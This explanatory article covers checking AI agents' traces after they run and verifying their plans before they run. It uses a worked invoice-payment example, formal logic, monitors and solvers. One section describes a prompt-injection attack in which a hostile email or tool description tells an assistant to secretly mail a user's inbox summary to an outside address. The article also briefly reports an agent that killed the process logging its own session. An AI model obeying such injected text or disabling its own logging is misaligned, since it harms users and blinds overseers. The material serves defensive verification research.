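# Checking an AI agent's trace after it acts versus verifying its plan before it acts

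## What is the difference between checking a trace and verifying a plan?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, often over many steps. A tool is an outside program, such as a file store or a bank's payment service, and a tool call is one request to it. Agents have begun to do work in which mistakes cost money. In October 2026, BILL, Visa and Billtrust launched a first live pilot in which agents pay approved invoices through suppliers' web portals, as Bramwell (2026) reported in *BILL Payment Agent Completes Approved Invoice Payments in First Live Supplier-Portal Pilot*. To find out whether an agent keeps to the rules, its operator can check its trace or verify its plan. The trace is the record of what the agent did in one run, so checking it covers only that run. The plan is a description of the steps to be taken, fixed before any of them runs, so verifying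 it covers every run the plan allows, before any has happened.

### Tool calls, traces, plans and policies

Some tool calls only fetch information. Others have side effects, which are changes outside the agent, such as deleting a file, moving money or sending a message. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only or destructive. A tool with no label is treated as one that may make destructive changes. The labels are only hints, since a supplier can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

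*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents' plans and actions, defines a trace as a sequence of entries, each recording a tool, the arguments the agent passed to it and the result. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also includes instructions, retrieved documents, memory operations and messages between agents. The narrower record is usually enough for rules about tool calls. Both records contain much more than the agent's final answer. Wang and colleagues point out that an answer can be correct without revealing whether the tool calls behind it were justified.

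Papers differ on what a plan may contain. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, defines a plan as a finite sequence of actions, something like a trace written in advance. The plans in *Soteria* have branches, and *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) counts any computer program as a plan, including programs with loops. The broader definitions matter here because a plan with branches has many possible traces, depending on what the tools return, so reading one trace doesn't show the whole plan.

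A policy is a rule about what the agent may, must or must not do, stated precisely enough for someone to check it. It is easy to be imprecise. *Understanding Cedar policies*, AWS's guide to the language its cloud customers use to write rules for their agents, gives the example of a tool that may refund "$500 or less". The code below that sentence permits only amounts under $500, so it does not permit a refund of exactly $500, even though the sentence does.

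### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose that a bookkeeping firm pays suppliers' invoices on behalf of its clients and gives the job to an agent with four tools:

- `read_invoice` returns the client's name, the amount and whether the invoice is urgent.
- `get_approval` puts the invoice to a manager and returns yes or no.
- `pay` transfers the money.
- `send_receipt` mails a receipt to the client.

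Reading an invoice changes nothing outside the agent. Asking the manager a question is a harmless side effect, but making the payment and sending the mail are side effects that can do damage. The firm has three rules.

- **Rule A:** the assistant makes no payment above 500 euros without earlier approval of that invoice.
- **Rule B:** a receipt eventually follows every payment.
- **Rule C:** mail to one client does not depend on another client's invoices.

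He and colleagues write their policies as logical formulas over the trace, and rule A fits the same mould:

∀ p : pay. p.amount > 500 ⇒ ∃ g : get_approval. g ≺ p ∧ g.invoice = p.invoice ∧ g.result = yes

The formula means that for every payment p above 500 euros, there is an earlier approval call g for the same invoice that returned yes. Each condition rules out a different mistake. Without the condition on the invoice number, approval of one invoice would allow payment of another, and a refusal would count as approval if the result didn't have to be yes.

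On Monday the assistant handles invoice 1041, for 900 euros, on behalf of a client called Alder. The invoice is not urgent. The run leaves this trace:

| Step | Tool | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice` | 1041 | Alder, 900 euros, not urgent |
| 2 | `get_approval` | 1041 | yes |
| 3 | `pay` | 1041, 900 euros | transfer confirmed |
| 4 | `send_receipt` | 1041 | mail sent to Alder |

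The trace is clean on rules A and B. The payment exceeds 500 euros, an approval of the same invoice precedes it, and a receipt follows. The plan behind the run is six lines long:

```
1  inv = read_invoice(id)
2  if inv.amount > 500 and not inv.urgent:
3      answer = get_approval(id)
4      if answer != "yes": stop
5  pay(id, inv.amount)
6  send_receipt(id)
```

The fault is in line 2. The assistant asks for approval only when an invoice is both large and not urgent, so an urgent invoice for 900 euros goes straight from line 1 to line 5, and the firm pays it without approval. In a correct plan, line 2 would be `if inv.amount > 500:`. On invoice 1041, both plans make the same four calls.

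He et al. give a close parallel from an airline's booking system. Their policy allows an agent to cancel a reservation only after calling a tool that confirms the passenger has not yet flown any part of it. The faulty plan looks up the reservation and cancels it if no more than 24 hours have passed since booking, without ever calling that tool. The required call is missing from every path to a cancellation, so the trace of any one cancellation would expose the fault, whereas in the invoice plan the required call is missing from only one path.

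### The three moments at which a check can take place

Dantas and colleagues sort the 38 studies in their survey by when the check happens. The check comes before execution in 15 studies, during it in 8 and after it in 6. It has no definite time in the other 9. The timing affects what information the checker has and what it can still prevent.

**Before anything runs**, the checker works from the plan, the policy and the tool contracts. A tool contract is a statement of what must hold before a call to a tool and what holds afterwards, for instance that `pay` requires a positive amount and returns a confirmation. Nobody has read an invoice yet, so the amount and the urgency could be anything, and the checker has to go through the possibilities. For the invoice plan there are four:

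- The amount is 500 euros or less. The assistant pays and sends a receipt, and rule A does not apply.
- The amount is above 500, the invoice is not urgent and the manager agrees. This is Monday's trace.
- The amount is above 500, the invoice is not urgent and the manager refuses. The plan stops at line 4 with no payment.
- The amount is above 500 and the invoice is urgent. The assistant pays without approval, against rule A.

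The last path is enough to reject the plan. Since no tool has run, rejecting the plan prevents every side effect, including those of the three harmless paths. This check needs the complete plan in advance, but many agents never write one because they choose each step after seeing the previous step's result.

**Before each action**, the checker works from the calls made so far, their real results, and the one call the agent proposes. This kind of checker is a gate, which either allows the call or blocks it. *Soteria* contains one alongside its plan verifier, and AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a commercial service that evaluates each of an agent's tool requests before allowing it. Suppose that urgent invoice 1042, for 900 euros, arrives on Tuesday, and the assistant reads it and proposes to pay. A gate that enforces rule A checks the reading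 of the invoice and the proposed payment, finds no approval between them, and blocks the payment. However, it can't block actions the agent has already taken or examine steps the agent hasn't yet proposed.

**After the run**, the checker has the finished trace, with the actual arguments and results of every call, so it doesn't have to consider what an invoice might have contained. But it can no longer prevent a breach in that run. If invoice 1042 was paid on Tuesday, a check on Wednesday will find the breach of rule A in the trace. The firm can then ask the supplier for the money back and correct line 2 before the next urgent invoice. Dantas and colleagues describe such checks as useful for auditing and later learning.

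Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* (2025) arranges much the same options in a progression, from auditing recorded logs, to monitoring runs live and aborting suspicious ones, to proving safety before execution. Meijer favours proof because an audit may come after all the damage is done, and live monitoring may stop a run only after some of it is done.

### Safety, liveness and rules that compare runs

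Rules A and B both concern the order of calls in a trace, but they behave very differently when checked. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, named the two kinds of rule safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made the distinction exact by asking whether a run can reach a point after which no continuation could satisfy the rule.

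For a safety property, every violation contains such a point. In symbols, if a run σ breaks the rule P, then there is some number of steps i such that the first i steps of σ, followed by any continuation β whatever, still break P:

σ ∉ P ⇒ ∃ i ∀ β : σ[first i steps] β ∉ P

Rule A is of this kind. Once the assistant has paid invoice 1042 without approval, it has broken the rule for good. The manager's approval an hour later would not change this, because the rule requires approval before payment. The first two entries of the trace are enough to prove the violation.

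For a liveness property there is never such a point. Every unfinished run α, however long, has some continuation β with which it satisfies the rule:

∀ α ∃ β : αβ ∈ P

Rule B is an example, and Alpern and Schneider call rules of this form "guaranteed service". If Monday's trace is cut off after step 3, when the money has gone but no receipt has been sent, the assistant has not yet broken rule B, because the receipt may be the next call. This is still true an hour later, or after a hundred more calls about other invoices. If the assistant shuts down for good at that point, it has broken the rule, but proving this requires knowing that no more calls will come, which a list of the calls so far cannot show. Adding a deadline, as in "A receipt follows every payment within 24 hours", makes the rule a safety property, provided that the trace records the time, because once 24 hours have passed without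 a receipt, sending one later cannot repair the breach.

The software newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies every safety property. An assistant that never pays an invoice obeys rule A, and it also obeys rule B, since a receipt is due only after a payment. To make the assistant do its job, the firm would need a further liveness rule, for instance that the assistant eventually pays every invoice the firm receives unless the manager refuses it. An idle assistant would break that rule, because invoices arrive whether or not it acts.

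Rule C is about pairs of traces rather than single traces, so it is neither a safety nor a liveness property in this sense. Suppose a client called Birch receives a receipt that says "Your next payment may take a day longer than usual." The reason could be a bank holiday, or it could be a large transfer for Alder, in which case the mail reveals something about Alder's business. The mail reads the same either way. Comparing two runs that are identical (including any randomness in the language model's output) except for Alder's invoices would settle the matter. If Birch's mail differs between the two runs, it depends on Alder's invoices and the assistant has broken rule C.

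Clarkson and Schneider (*Hyperproperties*, 2009) call rules of this kind hyperproperties. An ordinary trace property divides traces into allowed and forbidden ones, so a checker can judge each trace on its own. A hyperproperty divides whole systems this way, treating each system as the set of all the traces it can produce. Clarkson and Schneider classify guaranteed service as a trace property, along with ordering rules such as a ban on writing to the network after reading a file. Every policy they investigated on the flow of secret information was a hyperproperty. Pérez-Acle also defines confidentiality by comparison, requiring a program's published output to be identical for both values of a secret bit.

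### Sound and complete checkers

A checker is sound if it never allows a plan or action that breaks the policy, and complete if it allows every plan or action that obeys the policy. Either property is trivial to achieve alone, because a checker that rejects everything is sound and one that allows everything is complete.

More realistic checkers fail in less obvious ways. A checker that admits a plan whenever `get_approval` appears somewhere above `pay` in the text would admit the faulty invoice plan, because line 3 is above line 5. It is therefore not sound for rule A. A stricter checker might require every path to `pay` to first go through a `get_approval` call that concerns the same invoice and returns yes. It is sound for rule A and rejects the faulty plan. But it is not complete, because it also rejects the corrected plan, which correctly pays a 40-euro invoice without asking the manager.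 To admit the corrected plan and still reject the faulty one, a checker has to analyze amounts as well as the order of calls.

Pérez-Acle also applies "sound" and "complete" to a pair of lists, one of permitted plans and one of forbidden plans. The pair is sound if every entry is on the right list, complete if every plan is on one of the lists, and exact if it is both. In either usage, soundness and completeness depend on the policy. For example, the stricter checker is sound for rule A but not for rule B, because it would admit a plan that gets approval for every invoice and pays it but never sends a receipt, as rule B requires.

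## What can one finished trace show, and what can it not?

A finished trace contains the amounts, approvals and confirmations that the tools returned. To decide whether the invoice assistant obeys rule A, someone checking the plan has to work out which amounts could reach the `pay` step, whereas someone checking Monday's trace can read that the amount was 900 euros. Checking the trace requires no tool contract or other model of how the tools behave. It also always ends, because the trace is finite, while checks on arbitrary programs are not guaranteed to end.

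### Checking rule A in one pass

The usual tool for checking a trace is an automaton, a machine that is always in one of a fixed set of states and may change state with each entry it reads. *What can You Verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2010) calls such a machine a monitor. It gives a verdict after each step of a run.

For rule A, the firm needs one automaton per invoice, with the states "unapproved", "approved" and "breached". Every invoice starts as unapproved. A yes from `get_approval` moves it to approved, while a payment above 500 euros moves it from unapproved to breached. A breached invoice stays breached, and all other calls leave the state unchanged. The table applies the automaton to Monday's trace and then to the trace of Tuesday's urgent invoice, assuming no gate stops the payment.

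| Entry | Call | Result | State of that invoice afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `read_invoice` 1041 | 900 euros, not urgent | unapproved |
| 2 | `get_approval` 1041 | yes | approved |
| 3 | `pay` 1041, 900 euros | confirmed | approved |
| 4 | `send_receipt` 1041 | sent | approved |
| 5 | `read_invoice` 1042 | 900 euros, urgent | unapproved |
| 6 | `pay` 1042, 900 euros | confirmed | **breached** |
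| 7 | `send_receipt` 1042 | sent | breached |

Each entry takes one lookup and at most one change of state, so the time to check a trace is proportional to its length. The checker never has to reread earlier entries, because the state holds everything about the past that matters for rule A.

For these two runs, the check misses no breaches and raises no false alarms, but it tests only rule A as written. If the assistant had paid invoice 1041 twice, the automaton would have accepted both payments, because the same approval precedes each. The firm would need another rule to catch a duplicate payment.

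### The same answer from different conduct

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) introduces a language for writing such rules about agents. The language is based on first-order linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" (G) and "eventually" (F) to ordinary logic and lets a rule range over values such as files or invoices. For example, G(search → F cite) requires a call to `cite` at some point after every call to `search`.

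Elkoussy and Perez open with two runs by an agent that answers questions about code. Both runs start from the same prompt and end with the same correct answer. In the first, the agent searches the code, reads a file and looks up a term before answering. In the second, it calls no retrieval tool. Checking only the answer can't distinguish the runs. Elkoussy and Perez apply three rules to the traces: a search comes before the answer, the agent reads a file, and everything named in the answer appears in some tool's result. The first run satisfies all three rules, and the second breaks all three.

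To measure conduct over many rules, they give each rule a weight and compute a compliance score:

C = 1 − (weight of the broken rules) / (weight of all the rules)

Tuesday's run breaks rule A and keeps rule B. If the bookkeeping firm gave rule A a weight of 3 and rule B a weight of 1, the run would score 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. With the weights swapped, it would score 0.75, so the score means little without the weights.

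Elkoussy and Perez ran seven language models on twelve kinds of procedure, 360 runs per model, using artificial tools that do arithmetic. A model's accuracy was often a poor guide to how well it followed the procedure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the right answer in 94% of runs but passed 15% of the checks on the overall order of calls. Qwen3-Next-80B had the second-highest compliance score, 0.87, but gave the right answer in only 43% of runs.

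The same rules can also be used to check an agent's calls before they run. When the check blocked an offending call with a warning, but let it through if the agent insisted, compliance rose for five of the seven models. With a stricter version that ended the run after three breaches of the same rule, compliance for three models fell below its level without these checks.

The third use is training. Elkoussy and Perez fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, with a reward that gave half the weight to the compliance score. On two kinds of procedure left out of the training data, the model's compliance rate rose from 0.63 to 0.80 and its accuracy from 8% to 46%. The gain is large, but it comes from one small model and tools much tidier than a bank's payment service.

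They also tested the third rule from the opening example on questions about 16 real code repositories. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered about half the questions correctly, but none of the correct answers rested entirely on what the tools had returned. With a stricter prompt, more traces passed, but most of the additional passes were refusals, which satisfy the rule automatically because they name nothing. An assistant that never pays an invoice satisfies rule A in the same way.

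### Paths the run did not take

One trace with a breach proves that the invoice plan is faulty. A clean trace proves much less, because a run can miss the faulty branch, as Monday's did. The firm could compensate by checking more runs, using probability theory to estimate roughly how many it would need.

Suppose that 2% of invoices are both large and urgent. Each run then has a 98% chance of missing the fault, and the chance that 100 independent runs all miss it is

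0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

If the plan is faulty, there is still about a 13% chance that the firm would check 100 traces and find them all clean. The firm would need 149 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once.

In practice the firm doesn't know the 2%, and has to reason backwards from the clean traces. If breaches occur at a rate p per run, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

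(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and for small p, p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, the firm can conclude with 95% confidence after 100 clean runs that the breach rate is below about 3%. At that rate, a firm that pays 10,000 invoices a year could still make up to about 300 unapproved payments. It would need about 30,000 clean runs to lower the bound to one in 10,000.

Even then, the bound holds only for the same mix of tasks. If the firm takes on a construction company as a client and the share of large, urgent invoices rises from 2% to 20%, the breach rate rises tenfold, even though the plan hasn't changed. The runs also have to be independent. A hundred invoices from one supplier who never marks anything urgent are closer to one observation than to a hundred.

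The firm could do far better by choosing its tests. One trial run with a large, urgent invoice would expose the fault. But the firm would know to vary the urgency only if someone read line 2 of the plan or made a lucky guess.

### Rules that one trace cannot settle

Rule B requires that a receipt eventually follow every payment. This is a liveness property, so no unfinished trace can break it. A monitor that gives only final verdicts would report "don't know" after Monday's payment and again after the receipt, since another payment could follow. Falcone and colleagues find this unsatisfactory and propose adding the verdicts "currently false" and "currently true", which would at least give the firm a list of payments that still lack a receipt. Elkoussy and Perez check rules of this kind only after the run ends, when "currently false" becomes "false".

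For an assistant that runs indefinitely, that moment never comes. The technical term is monitorability. As *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* (2024) explains it, a rule is monitorable if every finite trace u has some extension v after which the monitor can give a final verdict:

∀ u ∃ v : the trace uv settles the rule

Rule A is monitorable because, after any clean trace, an unapproved payment of 900 euros would show that the rule had been broken. Rule B is not monitorable because, whatever has happened so far, every payment could still get a receipt, or a future payment could never get one, so the monitor can never stop and give a verdict.

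One finished trace cannot show whether the agent followed Rule C, that mail to one client does not depend on another client's invoices. Rule C is a hyperproperty, a property of a set of traces, so no single trace can violate it. AgentLTL cannot express such rules, and Falcone and colleagues exclude them from their study.

A monitor can still check some rules that relate different runs if it has several traces. *Monitoring Second-Order Hyperproperties* distinguishes monitors that watch a fixed number of runs side by side from monitors that receive finished traces one after another. The second kind must compare each new trace with the earlier ones. For a rule about pairs, 100 traces make 4,950 pairs. *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018) reduces this work by discarding a stored trace when another trace imposes requirements at least as strict on future traces.

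Once a monitor finds a pair of traces that breaks rule C, no further trace can undo the violation. *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (2024) likewise classifies non-interference, the classic rule of this kind, as one whose violations a monitor can report. That result is for a fixed number of traces.

Ordinary business hardly ever produces two runs that differ only in Alder's invoice, because the other invoices change from day to day and the language model makes different random choices. The firm would have to create the second run itself, by replaying Monday in a test copy of its systems with the same random choices and a 90-euro invoice for Alder instead of the 900-euro one. If Birch's mail stays the same, the firm has learned that changing the amount from 900 to 90 euros doesn't affect it, but a different amount still could.

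### Incomplete and unreliable records

Everything so far assumes that the trace matches what happened. It may not, even if every tool result in it is genuine. The payment service may return "transfer confirmed" on Monday, and the transfer may then bounce overnight. Or the agent may run a script that makes forty payments, while the trace shows only the one call that ran it.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) tests Sauron, a language-model checker that reads both the trace and the final state of the environment, such as stored files and account data. The researchers built pairs of runs, one clean and one with a planted fault. In one group of 49 pairs, the agent's attempt to save a change silently failed. Two competing checkers with access to the full trace flagged the clean runs more often than the faulty ones. Sauron, which compared the actions with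 the final state, flagged all 49 faulty runs and none of the clean ones. Real faults may be less regular than planted ones, but the comparison makes a good case for checking the final state as well as the trace.

How much a trace can prove also depends on who writes it. Wang and colleagues separate how a record is produced from how well it is protected against later changes, and they found little reporting of logs that reveal tampering in the 71 works they reviewed. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that killed the process recording its own session, in a run that the benchmark still scored as solved. If the assistant writes its own log, a clean trace is only the assistant's account of what it did. A log that the payment service keeps and the assistant can't edit is much better evidence.

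Logs also leave out information by design. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) planted faults in artificial runs and showed five language models either the full trace or a version reduced to the fields of common logging standards. With the reduced versions, the models still detected almost every failure, but they identified the step where it began at most 0.5% of the time. With full traces, they identified it between 34% and 97% of the time, depending on the model. Removing only the record of which item the agent had selected reduced this rate to zero for every model. For rule A, the equivalent would be a log that lists a payment without its amount or invoice number.

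In some of these tests, two runs with different faults looked identical in the log, so the only justified answer was that nobody could tell which fault had occurred. Two of the five models still named a culprit every time. Because of problems like this, *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) warns that a poor audit result may be due to the record or the method, and that the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

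### Finding the fault in a long trace

An automaton needs a precise rule, and for many failures nobody has written one. For example, an agent may misread a requirement early on and produce a program that doesn't work. Developers increasingly give such traces to a language model and ask it where things went wrong.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether a model can find the errors in a finished trace. Human annotators marked 841 errors in 148 traces, and a model had to locate each error and name its type. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did both for 18% of the errors in traces of agents answering research questions and 5% in traces of agents repairing software. Some traces were too long for some models to read.

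In October 2026, Sanayei and colleagues reported 44% and 10% on the same two sets, using Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the improvement seems to come from how Sauron works rather than from the newer model, since GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 22% and 4% with TRAIL's original method of reading the trace in one go. Sauron fetches small portions of the trace as needed, and a separate step checks every claim against the entry it cites.

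In other studies, the task is only to find the step at which a failed run went wrong. For Rahman and colleagues, this is the first mistake. In *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) and *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), it is the earliest error that caused the failure. The table gives the best result for each set of runs, except that it omits Scout, a small specialised model that Rahman and colleagues trained and that beat the general-purpose models listed.

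| Study | Kind of task | Average steps | Best checker | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | biological data analysis | 10 | GPT-5.5 | 63% |
| Rahman and colleagues | software repair | 28 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% |
| Rahman and colleagues | computer use | 33 | GPT-5.5 | 32% |
| Qi and colleagues | customer service | 29 | TrajDebug | 53% |
| Qi and colleagues | software repair | 120 | TrajDebug | 24% |
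| Zhang and colleagues | five mixed sources | 156 | RCTA | 24% |

The tasks and models differ too much for a strict comparison between rows, but long traces are clearly hard to diagnose, partly because they contain many mistakes and the damage often shows late or not at all. Qi and colleagues counted 381 errors in 50 failed runs, and the agents later repaired 62% of those that had not caused the failure. In the runs Zhang and colleagues studied, a median of 48 steps followed the decisive error. Rahman and colleagues found that 84% of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct.

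Newer models still have difficulty locating the original error in a run. *Fine-MFA* (November 2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, equipped with tools, scored 39 out of 100 on this task for runs by agents that work with images as well as text.

It is easier to tell whether a run failed than where it failed, but still not easy. On software repair, about two in five of the runs that GPT-5.5 flagged as failures had not failed, and Claude Opus 4.6 missed roughly two-thirds of the real failures.

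Some of the low scores may be due more to the question than to the models. When two people annotated the same run for Zhang and colleagues, they chose the same step only 40% of the time, and in 38% of cases their choices were more than 20 steps apart. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) includes a set of customer-service runs in which the typical failure was an action the agent never took. Always choosing the last step is right 96% of the time on these runs. GPT-4o did worse because it tended to choose an earlier cause, and its accuracy improved once the prompt specified that the step to name was the one at which the agent gave up.

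Models do much better when they are told beforehand what to look for. Sanayei and colleagues gave Sauron 2,586 specific criteria for 100 runs by a personal assistant, such as whether it had consulted a certain account before reporting a total. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron disagreed with the human verdicts on only 65 criteria. All but three of these disagreements were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed.

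## How is a plan checked before it runs?

The firm might have to check more than a hundred traces to find the fault in line 2 of the invoice plan, because only large, urgent invoices expose it. A plan checker can find the fault before the assistant reads any invoices.

The language model first writes the whole plan in a restricted format that excludes the kinds of program no checker can fully analyze. The checker then compares every path through the plan with the policy. If any path breaks a rule, the checker rejects the plan and usually returns the offending path so that the model can try again. Tools run only after the plan passes. Meijer calls this order "generate, verify, then execute".

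### A contract for each tool

The checker can't call the tools to see what they return, so it relies on their contracts. For the invoice assistant, the firm might write these:

| Tool | What must hold before the call | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | the invoice number exists | the amount is above zero, and the invoice is either urgent or not |
| `get_approval` | the invoice number exists | the answer is "yes" or "no" |
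| `pay` | the amount is above zero | the bank has confirmed the transfer |
| `send_receipt` | the bank has confirmed a transfer for this invoice | the client has the mail |

Each contract describes a single call, so none of them contains rule A, which relates a payment to an earlier approval. To check rules of this kind, He and colleagues give the checker a log of earlier calls that the plan itself can't read or change. For the invoice plan, one entry is enough. Call it `approved`. It starts as false and becomes true when `get_approval` returns yes for the invoice in question. Rule A then becomes a condition that must hold whenever the plan reaches `pay`:

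amount > 500 ⇒ approved

### Working through the invoice plan

The checker goes through the plan line by line and keeps a formula of the facts established so far. For a tool call, it adds the facts in the last column of the table. For a branch, it adds the condition on one side and its negation on the other.

| Point in the plan | What the checker knows |
|---|---|
| after line 1 | amount > 0, not approved |
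| before line 3 | amount > 500, not urgent, not approved |
| after line 4, if the answer was yes | amount > 500, not urgent, approved |
| after line 2, if the plan skips lines 3 and 4 | amount > 0, amount ≤ 500 or urgent, not approved |

The last two rows both lead to the payment on line 5. A run can arrive by either path, so the checker joins the two descriptions with "or". Call the result K:

K = (amount > 500 ∧ ¬urgent ∧ approved) ∨ (amount > 0 ∧ (amount ≤ 500 ∨ urgent) ∧ ¬approved)

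The plan obeys rule A if K guarantees the condition at `pay`:

K ⇒ (amount > 500 ⇒ approved)

A formula like this is called a verification condition. If it is true for all possible values of the variables, no run of the plan can break the rule at that line. The first half of K satisfies the rule because the manager has approved the invoice. The second half allows an urgent invoice above 500 euros with no approval. The verification condition is false for such an invoice, so the checker rejects the plan.

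In practice an automated solver does this last step. The usual kind is an SMT solver (for "satisfiability modulo theories"), which looks for values that make a formula about numbers, text or other data true. The checker asks it for a counterexample, meaning values for which K holds and the rule fails:

K ∧ amount > 500 ∧ ¬approved

For the faulty plan, the solver could return an amount of 900, urgent true and approved false, which matches the invoice that caused the breach on Tuesday. For the corrected plan, the second half of K becomes 0 < amount ≤ 500 ∧ ¬approved. A counterexample would need an amount that is both at most 500 and above 500, so there is none. The solver proves this for all amounts by logic, without trying each one.

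Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) shows the output of such a tool, which checks rules written in a language called CEL. The rules were supposed to block unapproved privileged requests to production systems. The tool returned an example of such a request that the rules would have allowed.

The contracts also produce verification conditions. `pay` requires a positive amount, and K guarantees one only because the contract for `read_invoice` does. If suppliers also sent credit notes, which have negative amounts, the firm could not truthfully guarantee a positive amount. The checker would then reject even the corrected plan until someone added a line to handle credit notes.

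He et al. send their conditions to an automated verifier called Dafny, and they also check that a plan can't get stuck. Suppose a plan has one branch for invoices above 500 euros and another for invoices below 500 euros. An invoice for exactly 500 euros fits neither, so the run can't continue. The check requires that what is known at a branching point guarantees that at least one branch applies.

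Rule B requires that a receipt eventually follows every payment. This is easier to check on the plan than on an unfinished trace. In the plan, line 6 comes straight after line 5 on every path, so each payment gets its receipt as long as the run isn't interrupted and the calls return.

Because long plans would make these formulas unwieldy, He and colleagues let a plan call smaller plans that the checker has already verified. They treat each smaller plan as a tool with a contract, so the checker doesn't have to look inside it again.

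### Plans written before the data arrives

Meijer mainly wants to prevent prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the agent will read. In Meijer's example, a user asks an assistant to summarize her emails. One email tells the assistant to send a summary of the mailbox to an outside address without telling her, claiming that legal compliance requires it. An agent that chooses each step after reading the previous result may well follow that instruction.

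Under Meijer's method, the model has to write the workflow before it fetches any mail. The workflow is structured data in which each step gives a tool, its arguments, a name for the result and the next step. The emails appear in it only as a placeholder, `emails_fetched`. The steps are fixed before the hostile email arrives, so the email can't add one. It could still distort the wording of the summary, since a model has to read the emails to write the summary.

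The attacker can also act earlier, by putting the same false compliance notice in a tool's description. The model may then write the forbidden step into the workflow itself. Meijer deals with this by adding a rule that forbids data from flowing from a source to a sink. The source is the result of `fetch_email`, and the sink is the body of `send_email` when the recipient's address is outside the company's domain. The checker follows the data from the fetched emails to the summary and then to the body of the outgoing mail, and rejects the workflow because this path connects the source to the sink. This technique is called taint analysis, and programmers already have tools for it, such as CodeQL and Semgrep.

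The bookkeeping firm could use taint analysis to check rule C, which can't be checked from any single trace. If nothing from Alder's invoices can reach Birch's mail on any path, Birch's mail doesn't depend on them. The analysis must follow branches as well as copied values. A plan that warns Birch of a delay whenever Alder's invoice exceeds 10,000 euros copies nothing from the invoice into the mail, but the warning still reveals that Alder has a large bill.

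An open-source implementation, Guardians, supports taint rules, automata that constrain the order of calls, and contracts checked by the solver Z3. *Guardians Synergies*, a design note from the related project clauz3, compares the two systems. clauz3 verifies ordinary Python programs but treats their tool calls as an unordered set. It would reject the mail to the attacker because the address isn't on the list of permitted recipients. But it has no clean way to express rule A, "approval before payment", because that rule depends on the order of calls.

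Some checks of model-written code are lighter. *LACUNA* (2026) has a model fill gaps in a Scala program, and the compiler checks each piece of code before it runs. The code must produce the kind of value the surrounding program expects, and it can use only what is available at that point in the program. The faulty invoice plan would pass a basic check of this kind because it gives `pay` a valid invoice number and a valid amount.

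In a 2026 talk, Meijer proposed that the model should supply a proof along with the plan. AI Engineer's *Make the Agent Produce a Program Before It Can Act* (2026) illustrates the idea in Lean, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. A plan in the example can read a file, delete a file, or finish with an answer. A plan that reads a file and counts its characters has a proof that it is safe, which must cover every text the file might contain. The policy forbids deletion by including no rule that counts it as safe, so no such proof exists for a plan that deletes a file.

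Checking a proof is mechanical even when finding it is hard, so the model that wrote it doesn't have to be trustworthy. The program that runs the plan does have to be trustworthy, because if it deleted files whenever a plan called for reading them, even a correct proof would not make the plan safe to run.

Meijer supports his case with argument and small examples. He acknowledges in his 2025 article that nobody had formally measured how writing the whole plan first affects an agent's ability to do its job.

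### Combining a graph with an automaton

Many developers already build agents around an explicit graph, in which nodes are steps and edges are the permitted transitions between them. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from agents built with the popular frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, so developers don't have to describe the agent again for the checker.

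Some faults are visible in the graph alone. In one example, a developer adds a step that drafts replies to ordinary emails but forgets to connect it to the step that sends them, so the replies are never sent. Agentproof finds this dead end by searching the graph and prints the path that leads to it.

Rules about order need an automaton as well. The automaton for rule A had the states "unapproved", "approved" and "breached". The graph doesn't contain amounts, so take a simpler version in which any payment without approval is a breach. The checker searches the graph and the automaton together, keeping track of pairs that consist of a node and a state. This combination is called the product of the two. For the invoice plan, the search goes as follows:

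| Pair reached | Pairs that can come next |
|---|---|
| read invoice, unapproved | branch, unapproved |
| branch, unapproved | ask manager, approved; **pay, breached** |
| ask manager, approved | pay, approved; stop, approved |
| pay, approved | send receipt, approved |

The search finds a breach on the path that goes from the branch directly to the payment, and it returns that path as evidence. Asking the manager counts as approval here because a refusal leads only to "stop". With six nodes and three states, there are at most 18 node-state pairs to check. Even if a plan has a loop and could run in infinitely many ways, the search will finish, because the number of pairs is finite and it can stop following a path when it reaches a pair it has already seen.

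The corrected invoice plan also fails this check. Its graph has the same edge from the branch to the payment, and Agentproof ignores the condition that limits this edge to small invoices. The solver avoids this false alarm because it takes the amounts into account. Xavier and colleagues prove that their product search finds every violation of its rules that a run of the graph could produce, but they acknowledge that it can raise false alarms, and they did not measure how often it does.

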